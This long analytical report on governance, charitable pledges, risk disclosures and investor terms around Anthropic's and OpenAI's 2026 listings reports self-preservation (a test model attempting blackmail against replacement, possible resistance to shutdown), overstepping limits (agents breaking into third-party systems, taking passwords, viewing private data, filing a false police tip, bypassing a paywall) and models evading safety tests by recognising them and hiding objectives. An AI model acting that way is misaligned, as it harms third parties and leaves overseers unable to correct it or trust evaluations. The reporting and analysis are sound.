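By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the co-founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would vote their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. An earlier charter required a shareholder vote above a set threshold and the approval of 75% of the board to change the trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum. The new rule keeps outside investors from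 leading an effort to overrule the trust, but leaves that power with people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares.

The directors whom the trust elects have closer financial ties to Anthropic than the trustees do. One of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, has 9,410 Anthropic shares through RSUs, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. That is a trivial sum for a billionaire, but a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering.

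Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the co-founders were no longer devoted to safety. The trustees could replace three directors at once, and the new directors could resign in protest or speak to regulators. To control the board, the trustees would need a seventh director acceptable to the founders' committee, and they would have to act before the founders and staff overruled them. The trust is probably better at delaying a bad decision and making it embarrassing than at preventing it.

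### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can replace them at any time. Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing duty. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model.

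However, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* in The New Indian Express. New investors have since diluted that stake, but even 20% would be worth $250 billion at the autumn's valuation. OpenAI also promised the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Anthropic's trustees have less power over their company, but their trust doesn't benefit from a high share price.

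A board with undisputed legal authority can still be forced to reverse a decision when employees threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safety decision.

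SpaceX doesn't make this argument. Its listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, and it has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Its AI business, xAI, was a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024. A Delaware company can do the same if its board and a majority of its shareholders' votes approve, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, the Class F share could supply that majority, but the board, which includes directors the trust elects, would have to agree first.

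### What founder control leaves in place

Founder control protects Anthropic from outside shareholders. If the company delays a model, shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot fire anyone. However, outside investors are not always the ones pressing for less caution, and they also cannot intervene if the founders take the risks. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, spent years resisting shareholders who raised policy questions at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

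Founders who control their companies do not usually seem to sacrifice profit either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The reason may simply be that investors grant special votes to the founders of the most promising companies. Still, there is no sign in the data that founders usually use their control in ways that cost shareholders money.

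Anthropic's founders could be different, since they say they want freedom from investors for the sake of safety. But each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The governance structure prevents investors from firing them, but it doesn't reduce their own financial interest in the share price.

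### What the founders and staff have promised to give away

The founders can reply that each of them has pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Dario Amodei set out the reasons in a January 2026 essay, in which he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit through the founders' pledges, two company programmes and the staff's own pledges.

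Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the commitments differ a good deal in how firm they are. All values below are at the $83 offer price.

| Commitment | Value | Terms | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | 80% of each co-founder's equity, with no timetable or named recipients | Not legally binding; each can revoke the pledge |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | About half the staff take part | Gifts are final once the shares reach a charity |
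| Company match | About $46 billion | Three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for one for newer staff | Anthropic filed the plan's terms with its S-1 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company at the end of June | Anthropic has handed over the shares, but it owns the fund |

The match makes giving very attractive. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the offer price, the company adds $249,000 to the donation. Many employees will put their shares in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. They cannot take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for the fund to pass the money on to working charities.

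Most of the money will also take a while to arrive, because many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is a reason to discount the founders' pledges somewhat, though he also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

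The Public Benefit Fund is the least independent of the four. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company rather than a foundation, which would have to pay out a minimum each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that decisions therefore stay with Anthropic and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

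### Whether a pledge removes the interest in a high price

A founder who keeps the pledge will have about $4 billion left of a $20 billion stake. If a delay cuts the share price by 10%, the founder loses $400 million and charities lose $1.6 billion. Someone with $3.6 billion lives much like someone with $4 billion, so the pledge weakens the founder's personal motive to avoid a delay.

A generous founder may care more about the share price than a selfish one. If the founder believes that good charities can save a life for $5,000, then the missing $1.6 billion could have saved 320,000 people, though in practice no charity could spend that much at that rate.

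A founder who counts lives this way should also count the lives an unsafe model puts at risk. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save an expected 320,000 lives if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 25,000. Amodei puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That covers more than extinction, but a founder who shares his estimate should still accept a long delay for even a small improvement in safety.

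Nobody can measure whether a delay lowers the risk by one in 25,000 or not at all, so a founder who strongly wants to fund malaria nets could sincerely come to believe that it makes no difference. Bengio, who had no $20 billion stake to protect, admitted to similar wishful thinking about AI.

Giving shares away soon would protect safety decisions better than pledging to give them later. A co-founder can stay in Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO, worth about $400 million at the offer price. The founders could therefore give away nearly all their shares once their lock-up ends and still control the company. If the recipients then sold the shares, both the founders and the charities would have little financial stake in the later price. A pledge with no timetable has the opposite effect, because the size of the eventual gift depends on the share price until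 the founder makes it.

### Charities that expect the money

Anthropic has given its charitable fund a particularly strong interest in the share price. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the new ones about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could roughly double the fund's value.

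Outside charities have a similar interest, though nobody has promised them anything specific. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) says the founders have not named recipients, which leaves AI safety groups guessing. These groups have good reason to hope for money, because many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety and global health. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to suit "where the money is".

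For a safety group, offending donors is probably a bigger danger than a fall in Anthropic's share price. Suppose a group that tests AI models has a budget of $20 million a year, half of it from Anthropic's staff, and finds a serious fault in a Claude model. If publishing the result cuts Anthropic's share price by 5% and these donors give 5% less, the group loses $500,000. If they take offence and stop giving, it loses $10 million. The group might publish anyway, and many of the donors would want it to, because they worry about AI themselves. But it would have a reason to soften the wording, much as a company does before a share sale.

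Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company announced the gift, so readers can take it into account when the group praises or criticises Anthropic. Gifts from employees will be harder to trace, because a donor-advised fund lets donors give anonymously. A safety group could address this by publishing how much of its income comes from each AI company's staff and limiting how much it accepts from any one company's staff.

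## What the companies disclosed as their listings approached

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent draft prospectuses to the SEC in June 2026. Over the next five months, both admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An outsider can therefore check whether Anthropic described danger more mildly in its prospectus than elsewhere, and whether either company delayed bad news to suit its IPO schedule.

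### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, or 28%. SpaceX gave them 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Quantinuum's section is long even though quantum computers don't raise concerns about resisting shutdown, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Length probably depends more on how new the business is and how cautious its lawyers are.

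The most alarming passages in Anthropic's section are about AI acting against people's wishes. The company writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. CBS News quotes the company as saying that its own models might "resist shutdown" or even engage in "blackmail" to stay in operation.

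Anthropic also admits that it cannot fully check its models. In a confidential draft that Reuters saw, it wrote that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model misbehaved in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of the tasks it recognised as tests, and it recognised nine tests in ten, evaluators would see misbehaviour in 1.4% of tests, less than a third of the real rate. In the public version, according to Nolan of Fortune, Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

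The danger grows as Claude does more of Anthropic's own work. It already writes a large share of the company's code and increasingly carries out research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine the work that is supposed to catch it, or give later models flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this kind of automation is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the automation fails. Investors are therefore relying on a process whose errors the company might not be able to find. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

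Some of the other warnings are unusual for a prospectus. Anthropic raises the possibility that its models "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status", according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. If governments came to agree, they could restrict what the company sells because of concerns about consent and "digital slavery". Anthropic also tells investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in OpenAI's safety record as well as its own.

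In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic did not say how much it spends on safety, a figure investors might have expected. The nearest substitute is the share of research computing that went to safety in one week of July, which was 6%. That share leaves out salaries, and a single week cannot show whether it rose or fell as the listing approached. A quarterly spending figure would be easy to produce and would let shareholders see whether safety spending falls when money is tight.

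### How the S-1 compares with Anthropic's other statements

Anthropic and its senior staff have discussed most of these dangers elsewhere, often in blunter language.

| Subject | In the S-1 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI could pose "existential risks" | Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%; Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade |
| Loss of control | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Amodei, in September: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet |
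| Keeping up with new models | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Hubinger, in September: Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" |
| Blackmail | Future models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | Anthropic's system card of May 2025: Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one test |
| The delay in training its next model | To protect the model from theft | Amodei, on 30 November: to improve security and alignment |

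The statements in the right-hand column are more specific and include numbers, dates and admissions about the present. Perhaps the most striking is Hubinger's remark about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), quoted in The State of AI. He posted it after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. "We have no plan yet" is a much stronger statement than "progress could outrun our safeguards" because it is about something the company already lacks.

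Anthropic's 2025 test put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to expose the affair. International Business Times UK says that Anthropic's warning to investors concerns advanced future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites reports that Anthropic also says some models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour. A reader who saw only the conditional warning would not guess how often the behaviour had appeared in a test, though Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody has suffered real blackmail.

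Anthropic's explanations for its training delay differed in emphasis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Preventing theft is a familiar business problem. In a later essay, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason for the delay.

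### Whether the S-1 plays down the danger

Mowshowitz objects partly to Anthropic's wording, saying that the company mentions existential risk only in the passive voice. The passage that reporters quote most often supports him. Anthropic writes that people have raised concerns about catastrophe "both within our organization" and outside it. It doesn't say in that sentence whether the company shares those concerns, although its chief executive plainly does.

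He also finds Anthropic unwilling to promise much. By his reading, it commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's June call for a slowdown already depended on its global peers agreeing and on someone enforcing the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The condition was therefore not a late concession to investors, and the company's position on it seems to have stayed the same between the draft and the public filing.

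Mills reads the S-1 in the opposite way and calls its warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs. Nolan says much the same. They compare Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, and by that standard the S-1 is extraordinarily frank. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says at other times, which is more useful for judging the effect of money because both sets of statements come from the same company.

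By that comparison, Anthropic used milder language about extinction with investors but was about as frank as usual about the limits of its tests. Possible reasons for the milder language include financial incentives and the legal risk of publishing a forecast. The admissions about testing fit the legal explanation better, because a company trying to calm investors would be unlikely to disclose that it may become worse at telling whether its product is safe.

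Anthropic's risk reports, which involved fewer lawyers than the listing documents, offer a comparison. In one, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, six days before the public S-1. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

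METR agreed on the grounds that Anthropic's models are safe because they cannot do very much. That should worry shareholders, because Anthropic's valuation depends on its models becoming much more capable, and each advance weakens that argument.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a frontier company's published account of risk looked better than its private one. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what its monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. It also let METR see them and publish an unflattering verdict during preparations for the largest share sale in history, which suggests that keeping investors calm was not its main aim.

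### When the incidents happened and when people heard

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 about four cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. It had already disclosed three of the cases in July and the fourth in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report, incorrectly calls them "previously undisclosed".

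The fourth case was the earliest, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. It accidentally disabled the computer by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times but had no way to do so. It then looked for other ways to finish and found a stranger's machine, because someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. It used a password from a stored file to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed system settings and viewed one person's private information.

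The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic later asked the model about the incident many times, and the model never gave that as the likely explanation. The company said it was less concerned about this case than the other three, partly because of the attempts to quit. It notified the victim and agreed to let METR investigate all four cases independently.

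Here are the main incidents whose dates are at least partly known:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | January 2026 | By September | By September | September |
| Anthropic: three other break-ins during tests | By July | By July | By 26 October | July |
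| OpenAI: break-in that outside researchers uncovered | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI: breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | June | Unclear | September | September or later |
| OpenAI: hack of Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | 9 October |

The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unintended ways with the website of the SEC, the agency reviewing its draft prospectus.

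Anthropic made its disclosures in July, September and October, before it priced its shares on 18 November. If the companies had timed bad news to suit their fundraising, we would expect those disclosures to have come after the pricing. On 25 October, the day before its S-1 became public, Anthropic said that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach aggregate voter counts from the state of Georgia. The incident was small, and a company trying to hide its failures would have had good reason to disclose it later.

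The listing may even have sped up Anthropic's disclosures. A company that has to put an incident in its prospectus might prefer to announce it earlier, in its own words, so that investors have absorbed the news before they place orders. In that case the law would have made Anthropic more candid, though in blog posts rather than in the prospectus. But OpenAI also published many incidents over the same months with no listing close at hand, which weakens this explanation. Both companies were probably responding to the Hugging Face hack, which had shown everyone what to look for, and to questions from reporters, researchers and governments. In October the Trump administration also told AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents and fix the problems.

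The months before July look worse. Anthropic's staff sold shares in April and the company raised more money in May, when its files already contained a record of the January break-in. OpenAI closed its spring funding round at the end of March, before its known incidents, but it filed its draft prospectus in June, around the time many of them were happening. Nothing public shows that Anthropic's leaders knew about the January case when they took investors' money. The company had the information only as a record that nobody had reviewed.

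### Why disclosure took so long

The best-documented delay involves the police tip. While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved homicide and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It submitted the form on 18 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and disclosed it publicly 11 days after that, on 9 October. About 87% of the time between the submission and the announcement passed before Anthropic found it.

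The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The department's spam filters had caught the message, so no detective wasted time on it. But a more convincing false tip could have misled an investigation for ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

Money could still explain slow detection, since a company chooses how many people to assign to reading old records. Anthropic had ample cash and could have paid for the search earlier. But until July there was little sign that such a search would find anything, and searching hundreds of millions of transcripts is hard even with AI to help. We would learn more from the date when Anthropic first had both the tools and a reason to search than from the date of any announcement. METR may be able to establish that date for the January case.

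Some delay in disclosing an incident after detecting it is also sensible. In one of the October cases, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's public analysis tool that let the model run commands on the server. Publishing the details before the university had repaired the flaw would have shown others how to do the same. Many of the affected organisations asked Anthropic not to name them, for similar reasons. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in their own statement.

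Possible criminal liability gives lawyers a reason for caution regardless of an IPO. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim who files a criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to act. He added that AI companies that use such incidents "for marketing and fundraising purposes, are playing with fire". A company facing that risk might delay an announcement while it works out whether it would be admitting to a crime.

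OpenAI's record is harder to judge because fewer dates are public. It disclosed the Hugging Face hack quickly, in the same month it happened, although Hugging Face is a well-known company that might have noticed the hack and disclosed it first. The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months. OpenAI may have been slow to find the breach, slow to report it, or both, and only its internal records could show which.

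### Seven versions of the same prospectus

Comparing drafts would better test whether the approaching sale changed Anthropic's language. A company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, so anyone can now read them all on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the first draft of 1 June, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October.

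Lawyers have started to compare the drafts, but mostly to learn about money and control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) finds that the first draft had no special share for the founders, who added it in a later amendment. It also finds that Anthropic cut some of its boasts, which the author takes as a sign that the SEC's staff had objected. The National Law Review tracks how Anthropic filled in the blanks for revenue and contracts. Neither discusses how the wording about safety changed.

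According to The Legal 500, Anthropic deleted a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but International Business Times Australia quotes the same phrase from the public filing. Anthropic may have deleted it in one place and kept it in another, or one of the two accounts may be wrong.

Press reports allow a rough comparison of the risk factors. The section grew from about 80 pages in the draft that Reuters saw to 93 in the public version. Anthropic kept many of its strongest phrases, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and "resembling blackmail", which appear in reports on both versions. However, it isn't clear which of the six confidential versions Reuters saw, and some of the growth could come from ordinary events, such as the September court ruling against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

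A full comparison would begin with the June draft, which Anthropic's lawyers finished before the public knew about any of the break-ins and before the SEC had commented. If that draft already contained the warnings about shutdown, blackmail and tests, Anthropic chose to include them without pressure from the public or the SEC. If the warnings first appeared in August, the summer's incidents or the SEC probably prompted them.

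The next step would be to compare individual sentences across the amendments. A change from "our models could access other organisations' systems" to "our models have accessed" them would show Anthropic becoming more candid, and the amendment's date would show how soon after discovering a break-in it made the change. Replacing a named behaviour or a number with a general warning would support the view that companies soften their language as a sale approaches. Deletions would be the most revealing changes, because readers can't see them in the final prospectus.

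The SEC's letters to Anthropic would help explain the edits. The agency normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest. Without them, readers can see that Anthropic changed a sentence but can only guess whether the regulator, the lawyers or the company's leaders wanted the change.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

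Reports in June said OpenAI might postpone its IPO because technology shares were volatile and it wanted a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman cited safety as a reason for waiting.

The order of events suggests that safety was not the original reason. The June reports came before the Hugging Face hack, and before the public knew about the May and June incidents. OpenAI could have known about some of those incidents privately, but nothing in the public record shows that it did. Safety would have seemed a strange reason in June, but by September it had become quite plausible.

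The price explanation has problems too. In November some investors bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, well above the June target, yet the company still plans to wait until 2027. By then, though, OpenAI wanted a higher valuation, and its difficulty in finishing the autumn round suggests that an IPO that autumn would have fallen short of what it wanted.

Safety and price are also hard to separate, because a company whose agents have just hacked someone will struggle to sell shares at the price it wants. Altman could have been sincere about safety while his bankers gave him the same advice for a different reason. But safety is the more flattering explanation to offer in public, because a chief executive who blames the market admits that investors might not pay enough.

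Postponing a share sale doesn't by itself make any model safer. OpenAI kept raising private money during the delay and could spend it on the same research. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is better evidence of caution, because it gave up a product it could have sold. OpenAI could make its safety explanation for the IPO delay more convincing by naming the problems it wants to solve before it lists and letting an outside evaluator confirm that it has solved them.

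Even if Altman delayed the listing for the sake of safety, the delay also keeps OpenAI's own account of its dangers out of public view for longer. Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders have no equivalent of Anthropic's 93 pages. The delay also gives Cooley and Wachtell, the law firms that Semafor says are working on OpenAI's offering, more time to study how Anthropic worded its warnings.

When OpenAI files, its drafts will become public, as Anthropic's did. The June 2026 draft should be the most interesting because it dates from the period when many of the company's known incidents were taking place. If that draft says OpenAI's agents "could" enter other people's systems, investigators can ask who at the company already knew that they had, and how many amendments it took before the filing said so.

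## What investors and computing suppliers can demand

Amazon must pay OpenAI $35 billion when OpenAI lists in the United States, and may not have to pay sooner. OpenAI's decision to list in 2027 therefore also delays the date on which it can be sure of the money. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the people who control OpenAI or Anthropic, but terms like these can give an investor influence that its votes do not.

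An investor could use that influence to ask for a milder system card or a later incident report, but no public evidence shows that one has. There is much better evidence that investors and suppliers have demanded other things, such as a new corporate structure or a minimum payment. Some of those demands make safety delays more expensive.

### What investors in private companies usually get

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years. It raises money from pension funds, universities and other backers, buys stakes in startups, and then has to turn those stakes into cash or tradable shares. Its managers typically keep about a fifth of the profit, and they struggle to raise another fund if the last one has returned nothing. A fund that started in 2018 and bought shares in an AI company in 2021 would want that company to list at a good price by about 2028. Losses from an incident that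 came to light in 2030 would then fall on whoever held the shares at that point.

Such a fund might negotiate a right to make the company register its shares for sale after a certain date. But that deadline probably matters less at frontier AI companies than at ordinary startups, because large corporations provide so much of the AI companies' money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

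Large investors in private companies also tend to receive regular accounts, and some have a board seat or send an observer. Holders of preferred shares can often veto a sale of the company or new shares that rank ahead of theirs. An investor with these rights could hear about an incident before the public does and urge managers to keep it quiet. The veto would give the request some force if the company needed to raise money soon.

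The clearest case of an investor using money to change a frontier AI company is SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI. SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October, though its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board. SoftBank was concerned with what investors would own, not with what OpenAI said about risk.

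### Amazon's promise to OpenAI

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms most of what the press reported about its $50 billion investment. Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March. It can buy the other $35 billion at any time, and must do so if OpenAI lists in the United States or meets "specified milestones". The commitment lapses at the end of 2028. Peers was therefore right to stress in *OpenAI’s Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* that the $122 billion consisted of commitments.

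The milestone is harder to verify. While the two companies were still negotiating, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the milestone could be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Amazon blacked out the definition in the published contract, *Equity Commitment* (Amazon, 2026), so readers can't check the report against it. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* treats the link to AGI as speculation and quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI isn't doing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His statement doesn't quite rule out an AGI milestone, because reaching this one would release money rather than end a deal.

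The contract fixes the price at about $688 a share. Amazon gains by buying at that price if OpenAI's shares are worth more, whether or not OpenAI lists. If they are worth less, Amazon would rather keep its money, and OpenAI can collect the $35 billion only by listing or reaching the milestone in time. The condition therefore puts most pressure on OpenAI when its value has fallen, such as after a serious safety incident. The $35 billion would then give its managers another reason to complete the listing and to avoid news that might stop it.

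In November 2026 some investors paid far more than the March price for OpenAI's shares, so the condition probably exerted little pressure. A listing in the first half of 2027 would also leave at least 18 months before the deadline.

Amazon negotiated some information rights too. OpenAI must tell it about any "Specified Event" within two business days after senior managers learn of one. Amazon blacked out that definition as well, but the contract lets payment wait until the event has ended, which would fit a legal obstacle at least as well as a safety failure. Before a payment, OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer must also certify that the company has kept its promises and that its assurances to Amazon are still true, apart from certain errors too small to do serious harm. An officer who knew of a hidden disaster might be unable to sign, which encourages OpenAI to be candid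 with Amazon but not with anyone else.

The investment also depends on a commercial deal. Amazon announced that OpenAI had promised to spend another $100 billion on its cloud services over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. A separate collaboration agreement lets Amazon offer services that use OpenAI's models, and the $35 billion commitment ends if that agreement does. The agreement's terms are private. A clause requiring OpenAI to deliver new models by fixed dates would make a safety delay much riskier, while one letting it withhold an unsafe model would reduce that risk.

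### Anthropic's notes and leases

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose a supplier lends Anthropic $1 billion and may convert it at $20 a share. At the offer price of $83, the supplier would get 50 million shares worth $4.15 billion. Accounting rules treat the lender's gain as a loss for the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the resulting charges at $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in that half-year therefore reflected its rising valuation rather than spending.

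A noteholder can demand repayment when its loan falls due, unless its notes have converted into shares, which the company does not have to repay. A listing removes much of that power. Amazon's notes and preferred shares in Anthropic, for example, were to become non-voting common stock at the IPO, according to the quarterly reports quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

Amazon has also made up to $15 billion more available to Anthropic, in stages, as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This ties more of Anthropic's funding to Amazon's data centres, but it does not reward Anthropic for releasing a model by a particular date, because Amazon must meet the milestones.

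Broadcom's terms come closer to a penalty for delay. The company supplies Anthropic with chips that Google designs, and Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The notes carry 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, citing Fortune. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $1.7 billion a year. If the notes converted instead, Broadcom could receive about $49 billion of shares for the $42 billion it was owed.

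A safety delay that cut revenue could trigger these terms, as could a price war or a weak model. The pressure depends on how far Anthropic's revenue is above the thresholds, and a company whose revenue grew 45% in three months may well be far above them.

Lenders have asked for protection against default. In October Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom will cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation. OpenAI faced a similar demand. The Information reported that Broadcom would finance chips for OpenAI only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40%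 of them. A lender with such backing has less need to monitor the AI company's behavior.

Anthropic says that IPO money could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources. If so, listing reduced suppliers' influence over the company while exposing it to the public market.

### Suppliers that also invest, sell and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own part of Anthropic, rent computing power to it, sell access to Claude and offer their own AI models. Customers who bought through cloud partners provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic told investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own models. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's warning that the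 companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

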